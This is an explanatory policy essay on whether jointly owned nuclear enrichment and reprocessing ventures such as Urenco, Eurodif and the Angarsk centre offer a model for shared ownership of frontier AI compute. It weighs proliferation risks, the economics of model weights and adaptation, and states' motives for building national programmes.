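# Jointly owned enrichment and reprocessing plants as a model for shared frontier AI compute

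## What joint ownership of a dangerous technology is meant to do

Since the 1950s, governments and companies from several countries have jointly owned plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel. Both processes serve power stations but can also supply the material for a nuclear bomb. In these multinational ventures, parties from three or more states own the enterprise and make decisions about it as a group. Some writers now propose a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, in which states would jointly own the largest computing clusters or a laboratory that trains the most capable models. Joint ownership is meant to give each state a secure share in a common facility so that it feels less need for its own, but a partner may learn there how to build one.

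### Why one plant can serve reactors and bombs

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share to around 3.5 per cent for the most common power reactors and about 93 per cent for weapons. Most newer plants use gas centrifuges, which spin a gaseous uranium compound at high speed inside a cylinder. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators feed that gas to the next centrifuge and repeat the step until it reaches the level they want.

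Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade comes early. In natural uranium, about seven atoms in 1,000 are uranium-235. Removing 800 of the other atoms leaves seven in 200, which is reactor fuel. Removing 192 more leaves seven in eight, which is close to weapon grade. (Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in the waste.) In separative work units, which engineers use to measure enrichment effort, reactor fuel at 3.5 per cent has already had six-tenths of the work that weapon-grade uranium needs, and research-reactor fuel at 20 per cent has had nine-tenths.

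Those fractions come from *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The agency's head had convened a group of experts from 26 states to look for alternatives to purely national plants. The group estimated that a good-sized conference room would hold enough centrifuges to make the uranium for one bomb, and that an established plant could produce that amount in as little as a few months.

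Reprocessing starts with used reactor fuel, in which some of the uranium has turned into plutonium. Workers chop up the fuel rods, dissolve the contents in nitric acid, and use solvents to separate the uranium and plutonium first from the radioactive waste and then from each other. A power company can mix the plutonium into new fuel, but a weapons programme can also make a bomb from it. The earliest reprocessing plants were built to supply the military with plutonium.

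By joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. But under Article IV, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that it honours the treaty's non-proliferation duties. The IAEA group concluded from the wording and negotiating history that this right extends to national enrichment and reprocessing. A rule limiting this work to joint ventures would therefore change the treaty's basic bargain. The group thought such a rule unlikely any time soon, so joint plants have to attract members.

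Inspectors can detect that a state has misused an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but the state still has the plant. The political scientist Lawrence Scheinman saw joint ownership as a way to control misuse as well as detect it, because a group of states would decide how the plant runs and where its product goes (*The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, 2004, reprint of a 1981 essay). Joint ownership is a much smaller step than the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international ownership of all dangerous nuclear activities.

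### The same vocabulary for AI

A developer trains an AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and needs only suitable chips to run it. Frontier compute means clusters of advanced chips large enough to train or run the most capable models. Like a centrifuge plant, such a cluster can serve both useful and harmful purposes. For example, engineers can use a model to find and repair flaws in software, and an attacker can use the same model to find and exploit them.

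In nuclear policy, proliferation means the spread of weapons capability to more states or groups. For AI, it means the spread of frontier capability. A government can buy chips and train its own model. A thief can copy the weights of an existing model. An engineer who changes employers can take along the methods that made training work. A developer can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to acquire part of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. Uranium has no equivalent, because a utility learns nothing about centrifuges from the reactor fuel it buys.

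### The bargain and how to judge it

A state takes a share in a joint plant instead of building its own. The share gives it a claim on part of the output and often a seat on the board. In return, the state leaves the sensitive work to the joint plant. The other members then have one site to watch, where foreign staff also work, instead of possibly several national sites with no foreign staff. In an AI version, the state would receive computing time or access to models and would forgo its own frontier training programme. The IAEA group expected states covered by a supply guarantee to renounce sensitive plants at least for as long as their supply contracts ran. It did not settle where permitted research would end and forbidden development would begin. An AI agreement would also have to define that boundary.

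The group judged such arrangements by two tests. The first, assurance of non-proliferation, is how far a joint arrangement reduces the danger of proliferation compared with a national plant under safeguards. The second, assurance of supply, is whether a member can count on receiving its share of the output, even in a political dispute. For the second test, the group considered the credibility of the guarantees, the price, public acceptance, and the safety and security of the plant.

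An arrangement can pass one test and fail the other. If existing suppliers promise to serve a state that builds no plant, no know-how spreads, which is good for non-proliferation, but the buyer depends entirely on governments that may one day refuse. The group therefore labelled each advantage and drawback it listed with the test or other factor it affected. It did not attempt a systematic ranking because there were too many factors to weigh.

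The group named five risks for the non-proliferation test. The table below lists each risk, its closest AI counterpart, and the condition that the group thought the nuclear risk mainly depended on.

| Risk | At a nuclear plant | At a joint AI facility | What it chiefly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | A member or the operator takes material from the plant for a forbidden use | A member or the operator uses the cluster for a forbidden training run, or turns a shared model to a forbidden task | How deeply a mixed-nationality team is involved, provided its members do not collude |
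| Theft | Outsiders or insiders steal weapons-usable material | Outsiders or insiders copy the model weights or steal chips | The quality of the plant's physical protection; for weights, also computer security |
| Diffusion of technology | Centrifuge designs or separation methods reach people without authorisation | Training methods or system designs leak, or someone distils the joint model from its outputs | How much access participants have to the sensitive technology |
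| Secret parallel programme | A member builds a hidden national plant, using the joint one as cover | A member trains a hidden frontier model with staff, chips or methods from the venture | Whether the plant stands in a state that did not already hold the technology; how good inspection is |
| Breakout | The host expels foreign staff and runs the plant outside the agreement | The host seizes the data centre, with its chips and any weights stored there | Whether the host already held the technology; how well partners can enforce the contract |

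A declared plant can provide cover for a hidden parallel programme because it gives the state an innocent explanation for almost everything the programme would need. The state has trained people and a reason to buy special equipment, and if inspectors find traces of enriched uranium, it can attribute them to the declared plant. A government with engineers in a joint AI laboratory could explain its hiring and chip purchases similarly.

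Members can be involved in a venture to very different degrees, and the IAEA group arranged these as a ladder. The AI examples are translations of its five rungs:

1. Supply only: the state buys fuel, or access to a model, under contract.
2. Ownership: it holds shares in the plant or the data centre.
3. Management: it takes part in running the enterprise, for instance through a seat on the board.
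4. Operation: its own staff help to run the centrifuges or the cluster.
5. Joint research, development, design and construction: its scientists help to create the technology itself.

Moving up the ladder reduces some risks and increases others. Foreign operators in the plant make it harder for a host to divert material unnoticed, but they are also best placed to take the technology home. The group treated access to technology as a separate scale, from full access to none, so a state can in principle own a share and vote without learning anything dangerous. But a state without access sees less of what the host is doing and has to trust the host's technical judgement.

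Scheinman's more basic reservation was that joint ownership by itself offers little protection and could even do harm by prompting states to deploy a high-risk technology before anyone needs it. The same objection applies to AI with little change. A consortium of governments that builds a cluster larger than any member would have built alone adds to the world's frontier compute, and only the national programmes that members actually give up offset that increase.

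### The five ventures

Most of the evidence comes from five nuclear ventures. Four began in Western Europe between the 1950s and the 1970s, and Russia set up the fifth in 2007.

| Venture | Dates | Members | What they shared | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurochemic (reprocessing) | Established 1957; plant ran 1966–1974 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey | Costs, training and reprocessing technology | Closed and dismantled |
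| United Reprocessors (reprocessing) | Created 1971 | British, French and German reprocessors | Market planning and technical information | Ended without building a plant |
| Urenco (enrichment) | Treaty of Almelo, 1970 | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands | Ownership, sales and centrifuge technology | Operating |
| Eurodif (enrichment) | Formed 1973 | France, Belgium, Italy, Spain; Sweden until 1974, then Iran | Investment and output, but not the key technology | Original plant replaced by Georges Besse II |
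| Angarsk centre (enrichment) | Proposed 2006, set up 2007 | Russia, with partners including Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Ownership and access to enrichment services, but not the technology | Still in being; under Ukrainian sanctions since 2023 |

Sources differ on some of the dates and members in the table. Eurochemic's entries follow *Press kit Successful decommissioning* (2008) by Belgoprocess, the Belgian company that dismantled the plant; the IAEA group dates the founding to 1959 and the end of operations to 1975. For Eurodif, the American National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers* lists Belgium, France, Spain and Sweden as founders, while the IAEA group and Scheinman leave out Sweden and include Italy and Iran. The table combines the two lists. United Reprocessors is a borderline case among the five because it owned no plant, and Scheinman classed it as a collaborative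 arrangement rather than a true multinational venture.

Scheinman's main finding about the four European ventures is that none began mainly as a way to prevent proliferation, which makes them an awkward model. Their members wanted cheaper fuel, a share of a new industry, or the technology itself. Eurochemic's whole purpose was to teach its members reprocessing. Where the ventures restricted the transfer of technology to outsiders, they did so chiefly to protect their business, and none required a member to give up national work in the same field.

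The IAEA group agreed that Urenco was founded mainly for commercial reasons, but recorded that the three founding governments also expected multinational management and political oversight to keep the technology from spreading. An enrichment plant on German soil was a sensitive matter at the time, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands, in a joint plant with an international team. Still, the European record is only indirect evidence about the bargain described above, because states stayed in these ventures, sometimes for decades, without ever promising to forgo a programme of their own.

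The British and Dutch governments each hold a third of Urenco's shares, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third, according to Urenco's *GRI Index 2025*. The German state may soon buy the utilities' stake. In November 2026, the newspaper Welt reported that Berlin was prepared to pay €4 billion for it, according to Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026).

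A British request is more troubling for the theory of joint ownership. In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help re-establish a fuel cycle for military reactors. British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the Treaty of Almelo bars the joint enterprises from making weapon-grade uranium for explosives but not for submarine fuel. The treaty also leaves Britain, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, free to use the centrifuge technology in a separate military plant.

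The partners could still try to block the supply of centrifuges through their votes in the manufacturer, which Urenco and the French firm Orano own equally. The panel expects them to let the project go ahead, and the Dutch foreign minister has told parliament that Urenco is obliged to cooperate. Britain had nuclear weapons long before Urenco existed, so the project would not add a new nuclear-armed state. But the case is relevant to anyone drafting an agreement for a joint AI venture, because after half a century of joint ownership Britain was still free to put the shared technology to military use, as the founding treaty allowed.

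Russia gave its venture an explicit non-proliferation purpose. According to Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, the network of fuel centres that President Putin announced in January 2006 was meant to offer states assured services while limiting the spread of enrichment technology. Under the founding principles listed by the National Academies, membership is open to countries that are not developing weapon-related nuclear technologies, partners get no access to Russian enrichment technology, and the benefits are supposed to outweigh the drawbacks of forgoing a full national fuel cycle. These terms are closer to the bargain in AI proposals than anything in the European ventures.

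It is hard to tell what the bargain achieved at Angarsk. Kazakhstan joined first, in 2007, and holds 10 per cent. It still cannot enrich uranium at home, according to CSIS's *Kazakhstan’s Emerging Civilian Nuclear Energy Industry*, but nobody can say whether it would have built a plant without the share. Ukraine arranged to take another 10 per cent in 2010, at an estimated cost of $200 million, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is finally joining the Angarsk center* (2010). In February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine imposed sanctions on the centre that run until 2073, according to BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*.

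## Checking how far the comparison with AI holds

A computing cluster closely resembles an enrichment plant in its physical facilities and supply chain, but much less in its product. How much AI planners can learn from these ventures depends partly on that resemblance.

### Large plants and few suppliers

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) first set out the comparison in full in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Uranium mining yields a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into reactor fuel or weapon material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model whose abilities fall above or below some danger threshold. Both chains are slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor them. The match is inexact because uranium is the material being processed, whereas chips process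 data. Sastry and colleagues therefore compare a single chip with a centrifuge and a data centre with an enrichment plant.

Chips are also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. A government can block a shipment of chips or count the chips in a building, but anyone can send an algorithm or a data set abroad in seconds. The largest clusters are easy to notice because they use so much power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projected that the biggest training run of 2030 could draw five gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

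AI's supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, controls trade in equipment with both ordinary and nuclear uses. Each item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. At many steps in the AI supply chain, Belfield counted only one to three companies. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so several plausible members of a joint venture already control something the others need. Chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to a topic overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

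The supplier counts are strong evidence that exporters could deny a state the newest chips, but weaker evidence that this would prevent the state from building a dangerous model. Belfield assumed that developers will keep needing more compute to build better models, and conceded that the case for nuclear-style institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

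### Fuel runs out and weights do not

A reactor uses up its fuel, so the power company must keep coming back for more. This gives the supplier continuing influence and the buyer's government a reason to keep its promises. Model weights are not used up, so a member that receives a copy can run it for as long as it has suitable chips. The member can also duplicate the copy at almost no cost, and the venture cannot take it back.

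Computing time is much more like nuclear fuel than model weights are. An hour that one member uses is lost to the others, and the venture can cut off a member that breaks the rules. How far the nuclear experience applies therefore depends heavily on whether an AI venture gives members the weights or only lets them use machines and models it controls.

Model weights also differ from nuclear know-how. Sastry and colleagues point out that information about weapon design has often not been enough to build a weapon, because a state also needs the material and the skill to work with it. Someone who obtains a model's weights can skip training, which takes far more compute than running the model. An AI laboratory, unlike Urenco, would therefore have to protect its product, the weights, as well as its methods.

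Enriched uranium has few uses, and its enrichment level is a good clue to the intended one. If inspectors find 93 per cent uranium in a plant meant to make ordinary reactor fuel, they know something is wrong. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and a hospital, a bank and an army's intelligence staff can all use the same weights. The owners of a joint enrichment plant can promise to make nothing above 5 per cent, but no equivalent measurement separates a civilian model from a military one.

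Because AI has a wider range of uses, a state also gives up more by leaving frontier AI to a joint laboratory than by leaving enrichment to a joint plant. Enrichment is one input to one part of its energy supply, whereas much of its economy and armed forces may use the AI that the laboratory controls.

AI clusters become outdated much faster than enrichment plants. An enrichment plant can stay useful for decades because separating uranium isotopes never gets any harder. An old cluster can still do the calculations it was built for, but frontier models keep needing more compute. The amount used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continued for three years, the largest training run would use 125 times as much compute as today's.

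This rapid ageing gives chip suppliers some of the influence that fuel suppliers have. Belfield notes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them within years or even months, so a developer that loses access soon falls behind. A host that seized a joint data centre would have the same problem because the chips would quickly lose value, although any model weights stored there would remain just as dangerous.

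### Algorithmic progress lowers the barrier

Enriching a kilogram of uranium to weapon grade takes as much separative work today as it did in 1945, given the same starting material and waste. Engineers have reduced the electricity and space this work requires, most of all by replacing gaseous diffusion with centrifuges. In AI, by contrast, the amount of computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, because developers find better algorithms and prepare better training data.

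In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho estimated that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. The range is so wide because developers often keep their compute figures secret and few tests of ability stay useful for long.

Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the gain at about threefold a year, but it tracked the cost of running models, not training them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the least training compute any model had used to reach a known level of ability. This measure is more relevant to proliferation, because a state that wants its own programme can try to catch up without inventing anything new.

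Suppose the members of a joint venture promised never to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model at home. After two years at Ho's central rate, a model trained within that limit could match one that would take 10²⁸ operations today. The equivalent would be 4 × 10²⁶ at the low end of Ho's range and 2.5 × 10²⁹ at the high end. No fixed limit would stay effective for long, so the agreement would have to let some body lower it, and members would have to accept reductions they had voted against. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one consumer chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and control through compute would probably be infeasible.

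Small clusters may not benefit as much as these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer training methods at several scales and found that some of the most important improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one comparison, a newer model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The study attributed 88 per cent of its estimated total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two such improvements.

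If that is right, a joint facility with a very large cluster would keep more of its lead over small national programmes. But Ho warns that the study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, from small experiments to 10²³ operations, and does not account for better data. It would be unwise to design a venture on the assumption that its lead will last. Sastry and colleagues suggest that control over compute may determine when a capability spreads and to whom, but not whether it spreads. They want societies to use the delay to build defences.

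### How much of the work is already in the product

Much of the work of enrichment comes early. The IAEA group noted that going from 0.7 to 2 per cent uranium-235 takes as much separative work as going from 2 to 93 per cent. A state that starts from commercial reactor fuel has about six-tenths of the work already done and needs less than a fifth as much uranium as one that starts from natural uranium.

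Much of the work on an AI model can also come early. In initial training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text to become a base model. Developers then adapt it, for instance by extending the length of text it can handle, showing it good answers or rewarding it for solving problems. They usually measure the work in GPU-hours, each equal to one AI chip running for an hour.

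The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for training, of which 2.664 million were for initial training. The much smaller model in *EngGPT2* (2026) took about 250,000 GPU-hours, including 235,000 for initial training. By contrast, the software company Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, a base model that the Chinese company Moonshot had published, and did most of the training itself. A Cursor employee put the base model's contribution at roughly a quarter, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026).

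| Product | Share of the work already in it | Share that comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel at 3.5 per cent, on the way to weapon grade | About 60% | About 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 base model | 96% | 4% |
| EngGPT2 base model | 94% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5, as used for Composer 2 | About 25% | About 75% |

Judging by the first two models in the table, a base model appears to contain an even larger share of the total effort than reactor fuel does. Later training for reasoning does not change this much. DeepSeek turned the V3 base into a reasoning model with about 147,000 additional GPU-hours, roughly 5 per cent of V3's total, according to figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). These numbers also leave out failed runs and experiments. Final runs make up less than half of developers' spending on research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute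 spending*. Someone who receives the weights benefits from the experiments without paying for them.

Composer 2 shows that adaptation can also be the larger part of developing a model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extensive further training on computer code, followed by practice on programming tasks. The more developers rely on this later training, the less others gain from receiving the base model alone. A venture could then share its base model and keep its best adapted versions to itself, but this would work only if members lacked the compute to adapt the base model themselves.

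Many countries would have enough compute to adapt an existing model, which takes far less than training one from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists two models of the same size. Apertus, a Swiss model, took about 6 million GPU-hours to train from scratch on 4,096 chips. SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages, took about 76,000 GPU-hours to adapt from Meta's Llama on fewer than 200 chips. That is about 1.3 per cent of the chip time, although the chips were not all of the same type. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) reported about 53,000 GPU-hours for adapting a model to Indian languages, not counting discarded runs.

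The comparison with uranium fails here because a state with reactor fuel but no enrichment plant cannot enrich the fuel further, however much of the work is already done, whereas a state with a base model needs only a modest cluster to adapt it. The state could adapt the model to a forbidden task as well as to its own language. The low cost of adaptation does help a joint venture, because members could have national versions of a shared model without national frontier programmes.

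Access to a shared base model might not satisfy states. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for its next model, but Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also announced that the company was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This is only one case, and it involves a company rather than a state, but Cursor still wanted its own base model when it had access to a good shared one.

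### Is non-proliferation the wrong framework?

Security policy researchers Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject nuclear control as a model for AI in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear system as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They see nothing equivalent in AI. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips.

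Kahn and Horowitz also argue that the value of AI rises gradually. Even one old nuclear bomb transforms a state's position, but a somewhat weaker AI model is only somewhat less useful. If freely available models are good enough for most business and military purposes, few states will need large stocks of controlled chips. They would rather build on bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, that set standards for widely available technologies.

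The contrast between AI and nuclear technology makes nuclear technology look easier to control than it has been. Many countries have uranium ore. The ability to enrich it was scarce, but it spread to Pakistan and North Korea despite export controls. The argument about gradual value is harder to answer. If a free model can do nine-tenths of what the joint model does, a share in the venture is worth little, and members will not give up much to get it. But free models could also make an agreement easier to accept, since a state could stay out of the frontier race and still have useful models of its own.

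*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list, but concludes that the comparison can be useful without close technical similarity because it supplies concepts, shows what to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, one study in the review concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to secure American nuclear dominance. An AI plan that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason, even though chips and uranium are physically different.

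Joint ownership can offer lessons for AI compute even where inspection methods do not transfer. Nuclear inspectors rely on the physical properties of uranium. Chips are not radioactive, for instance, so border detectors cannot pick them up, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. But arguments over who pays, who votes and whose order comes first arise because governments share something expensive that each also wants for itself, and they have little to do with radioactivity.

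Some ownership lessons, however, depend on the product. A joint enrichment plant can hold members to their promises partly because they need the next delivery of fuel. An AI venture that gave its members the model weights would lose that leverage. The owners would also differ, because governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies dominate frontier AI. The founders of a joint AI venture would have to bring those companies in, buy them out or compete with them.

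These nuclear lessons carry over to AI:

- States join when a shared plant gives them something better or cheaper than they could build alone.
- The founding agreement can decide for decades whether a member may put the shared technology to military use, as Britain's request to Urenco shows.
- A new joint plant adds to the world's dangerous capacity unless members give up enough of their own.

These weaken:

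- Control over a scarce input holds back national programmes, but for AI the required amount of compute keeps falling.
- Inspectors can infer a plant's purpose from its product, but tests of a model cannot give as clear an answer as an enrichment level.
- A joint plant can serve its members for decades, but a cluster needs new chips every few years to stay near the frontier.

These reverse:

- Members can take reactor fuel home without gaining the means to enrich it further, but a member that takes weights home can adapt them on a small cluster.
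- Each delivery of fuel leaves the customer needing another, but a delivery of weights makes the customer less dependent on the venture.

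## Offering states enough to give up national programmes

A government will leave enrichment or frontier AI to a joint venture only if it gets something it values more than its own programme. What that might be depends on why it wants the programme.

### Why governments want their own plants

The IAEA group listed four reasons for building an enrichment plant besides making bomb material. A government may want to depend less on foreign suppliers, especially if it is short of energy or foreign currency. Past suppliers may have let it down. It may want prestige and the industrial skills that come with a difficult technology. Or it may expect to enrich uranium more cheaply than its competitors and sell it at a profit. The group thought a credible international guarantee of supply would resolve the worries about dependence and unreliable suppliers, and that extra inducements, nuclear or otherwise,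 could make up for the lost prestige. The group suggested nothing for a government that expects to outcompete existing plants.

Ownership can offer a little more than a guarantee. According to Scheinman, the Eurodif partners also shared the orders for non-sensitive equipment. But no government can gain a commercial advantage over its partners from a plant they own together.

In 1981 Scheinman gave examples of states that he expected to resist joint control under almost any conditions. He thought Israel and South Africa would resist because they considered a weapons option essential to their security, India because it insisted on the equality of all states, and Brazil and Argentina because they valued the prestige of full national control. Brazil and Argentina later built enrichment plants.

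| Motive | In enrichment | In frontier AI | Can a share in a joint venture satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being cut off | A supplier may refuse fuel for political reasons | A foreign government may order a developer to withdraw its models | Yes, if the member trusts the joint supply |
| Commerce | Selling enrichment to power companies | Selling models and services built on them | Partly, through profits and contracts |
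| Prestige and equality | Mastering what the leading states have mastered | Having a national model at the frontier | Partly, if members have real influence |
| A weapons option | Material for a bomb | Military and intelligence use of the best models | No for enrichment; perhaps for AI |

AI differs from enrichment in the last row. Partners in an enrichment plant can satisfy a member that wants a bomb only by handing over weapon-grade uranium, whereas partners in an AI laboratory might satisfy a member's military wishes just by sharing the model. That member would then have less reason to build its own, but only because the venture had already spread the capability.

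### When a share is worth more than a national programme

A simple inequality puts these motives together. A government does better by joining the venture, and keeping its promise not to build, if

**rV + B > N − C**

Here *V* is the value to the government of a secure supply, after it has paid for its share of the joint plant, and *r* is the chance that the supply arrives when needed. *B* is the value of side benefits such as contracts, jobs and a vote. *N* is the expected value of a national programme, and *C* is its cost, including any sanctions by other states.

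Suppose a secure supply is worth 100 points. A national plant has a 90 per cent chance of providing it, so *N* is 90. The plant costs 20, so building it is worth 70. The joint plant's side benefits are worth 5. If the government thinks the joint supply has a 60 per cent chance of arriving, joining is worth 65, so it builds its own plant. At 80 per cent, joining is worth 85, so it joins. The two options are equal at 65 per cent.

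Other governments see extra value in a national plant. In the table, commerce and prestige add 20 points to *N*, and a weapons option adds 60. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Main motive | Value of building, N − C | Joining if r = 0.6 | Joining if r = 0.8 | Joining if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being cut off | 90 − 20 = 70 | 65: builds | 85: joins | 105: joins |
| Commerce and prestige | 110 − 20 = 90 | 65: builds | 85: builds | 105: joins |
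| A weapons option | 150 − 20 = 130 | 65: builds | 85: builds | 105: builds |

More reliable supply wins over the government that fears dependence, but not the one that wants the weapon, which would pursue a national programme even if the joint supply were perfect. The IAEA group warned that even a very lucrative offer might not dissuade a country "bent on proliferation". Other states would have to make the weapon less attractive, for instance through an alliance that protects the country, or penalise the programme with sanctions. In the example, they would have to shift the balance by more than 25 points.

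The inequality assumes that members keep their promises. A government that wants nuclear weapons may do better by joining and building them in secret. If the venture also teaches its members how to enrich uranium, such a government has one more reason to join. Technical training is a dangerous benefit to offer, even if honest members want it.

The calculation also leaves out a third choice, buying on the open market and building nothing. In 2005 the IAEA group found that several companies competed to sell enrichment and had more capacity than their customers needed. A power company that can switch suppliers gains little from owning part of a plant. Joint ownership is worth most to a government when suppliers are few, or when they all answer to governments it distrusts.

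An offer can be useful even when some governments refuse it. Scheinman argued that once a good joint plant exists, a government can no longer justify a national one by saying it has no alternative, so its decision to build is stronger evidence of its intentions. Suppose ten governments plan national plants, eight because they fear being cut off and two because they want the bomb. If the joint plant attracts six of the eight, the share of national programmes meant for weapons rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would know better where to look. But a government that refuses out of national pride would look just as suspicious as one that wants a weapon.

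### What happened when states made such offers

The first and most ambitious offer came in early 1946, when an American government committee produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which called for an international authority over the most dangerous nuclear work. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2010) recounts that the committee's members did not believe inspectors could keep national programmes peaceful. The financier Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations and added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

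The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It was already developing its own, and it could expect the United States and its allies to outvote it in any new authority. It abstained when the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan in December 1946, and it tested a bomb in 1949. In terms of the inequality, the Soviet government valued a national programme very highly and had little trust in the joint one, so a larger share of the electricity would not have changed its decision.

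Twenty-five years later, in 1971, the United States offered to share its gaseous diffusion technology with a multinational group that would build an enrichment plant. The governments it approached mostly wanted fuel. According to Scheinman, the group had to accept safeguards, let American companies compete for contracts and avoid competing directly with American enrichment plants. It also had to commit to building the plant before seeing the classified information it needed to judge the technology. The offer excluded centrifuges, which increasingly interested the Europeans.

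The Europeans declined because they would not commit to a technology they could not examine, though they had no objection to a multinational plant. They suspected that the Americans wanted to keep Europe dependent on American fuel. This suspicion made them doubt later American proposals that really were about non-proliferation.

In 1974, after the oil crisis, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger tried again at an energy conference in Washington. This time the United States was also willing to discuss centrifuges, and it dropped its demand for commitment in advance. Scheinman thought such an offer would have been well received in 1971. But by 1974 Urenco was under way and Eurodif was starting up, and their members did not want to unsettle either venture.

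Timing was part of the trouble. A government that has already paid for a programme saves less by abandoning it, so *C* has fallen and the joint venture must offer more. Even Urenco's founders had this problem. They planned to develop a single centrifuge design, but each had already invested heavily in its own and refused to give it up. In 1974 they agreed that each could continue with its own.

After India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, diplomats and engineers spent more than a decade in a series of international talks, looking for joint arrangements that many countries could accept. An IAEA group later reviewed the results.

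| Talks | Years | Main subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centres study | 1975–1977 | Regional plants, mainly for reprocessing | Technically sound, but with possible problems over technology transfer, security and obstruction by the host |
| International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation | 1977–1980 | Whether some fuel cycles carry less proliferation risk | No fuel cycle was inherently better; technical measures alone could not make up for weak institutions |
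| Expert Group on International Plutonium Storage | 1978–1982 | Plutonium storage under IAEA supervision | No consensus |
| Committee on Assurances of Supply | 1980–1987 | Principles of nuclear trade and emergency supply | No consensus; the committee stopped meeting |

None of these talks led to a plant. A United Nations conference in 1987, seven years in preparation, also ended without specific conclusions. Yet the studies generally found joint plants technically feasible and, given the expected growth of nuclear power, economically attractive. According to the IAEA group, the talks failed mainly because governments could not agree on which non-proliferation promises a state had to make before it could take part. Governments that planned to use plutonium as fuel also disagreed with those that did not. Then the growth of nuclear power slowed, and so did the feared spread of reprocessing plants.

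The European ventures avoided the dispute over promises by letting members keep their national programmes, so no member faced the choice that the inequality describes. Even so, the ventures sometimes delayed national plants. Scheinman reports that United Reprocessors persuaded Germany early on to put off a commercial reprocessing plant. By the time Germany took up the project again, environmental and anti-nuclear groups strongly opposed it. Scheinman also mentions the view that Urenco rotated its contracts among the partners partly to postpone an enrichment plant on German soil. Germany remained free to develop the technology throughout. A joint venture can thus delay a member's national plants without a formal promise, but only while the member is willing to wait.

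### Asking for renunciation openly

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed giving countries reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable cost in return for renouncing enrichment and reprocessing. Exporters would refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Yudin describes strong opposition both from countries without such plants and from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Many governments saw the proposal as dividing states with these plants from states without them, on top of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's existing division between states with nuclear weapons and states without.

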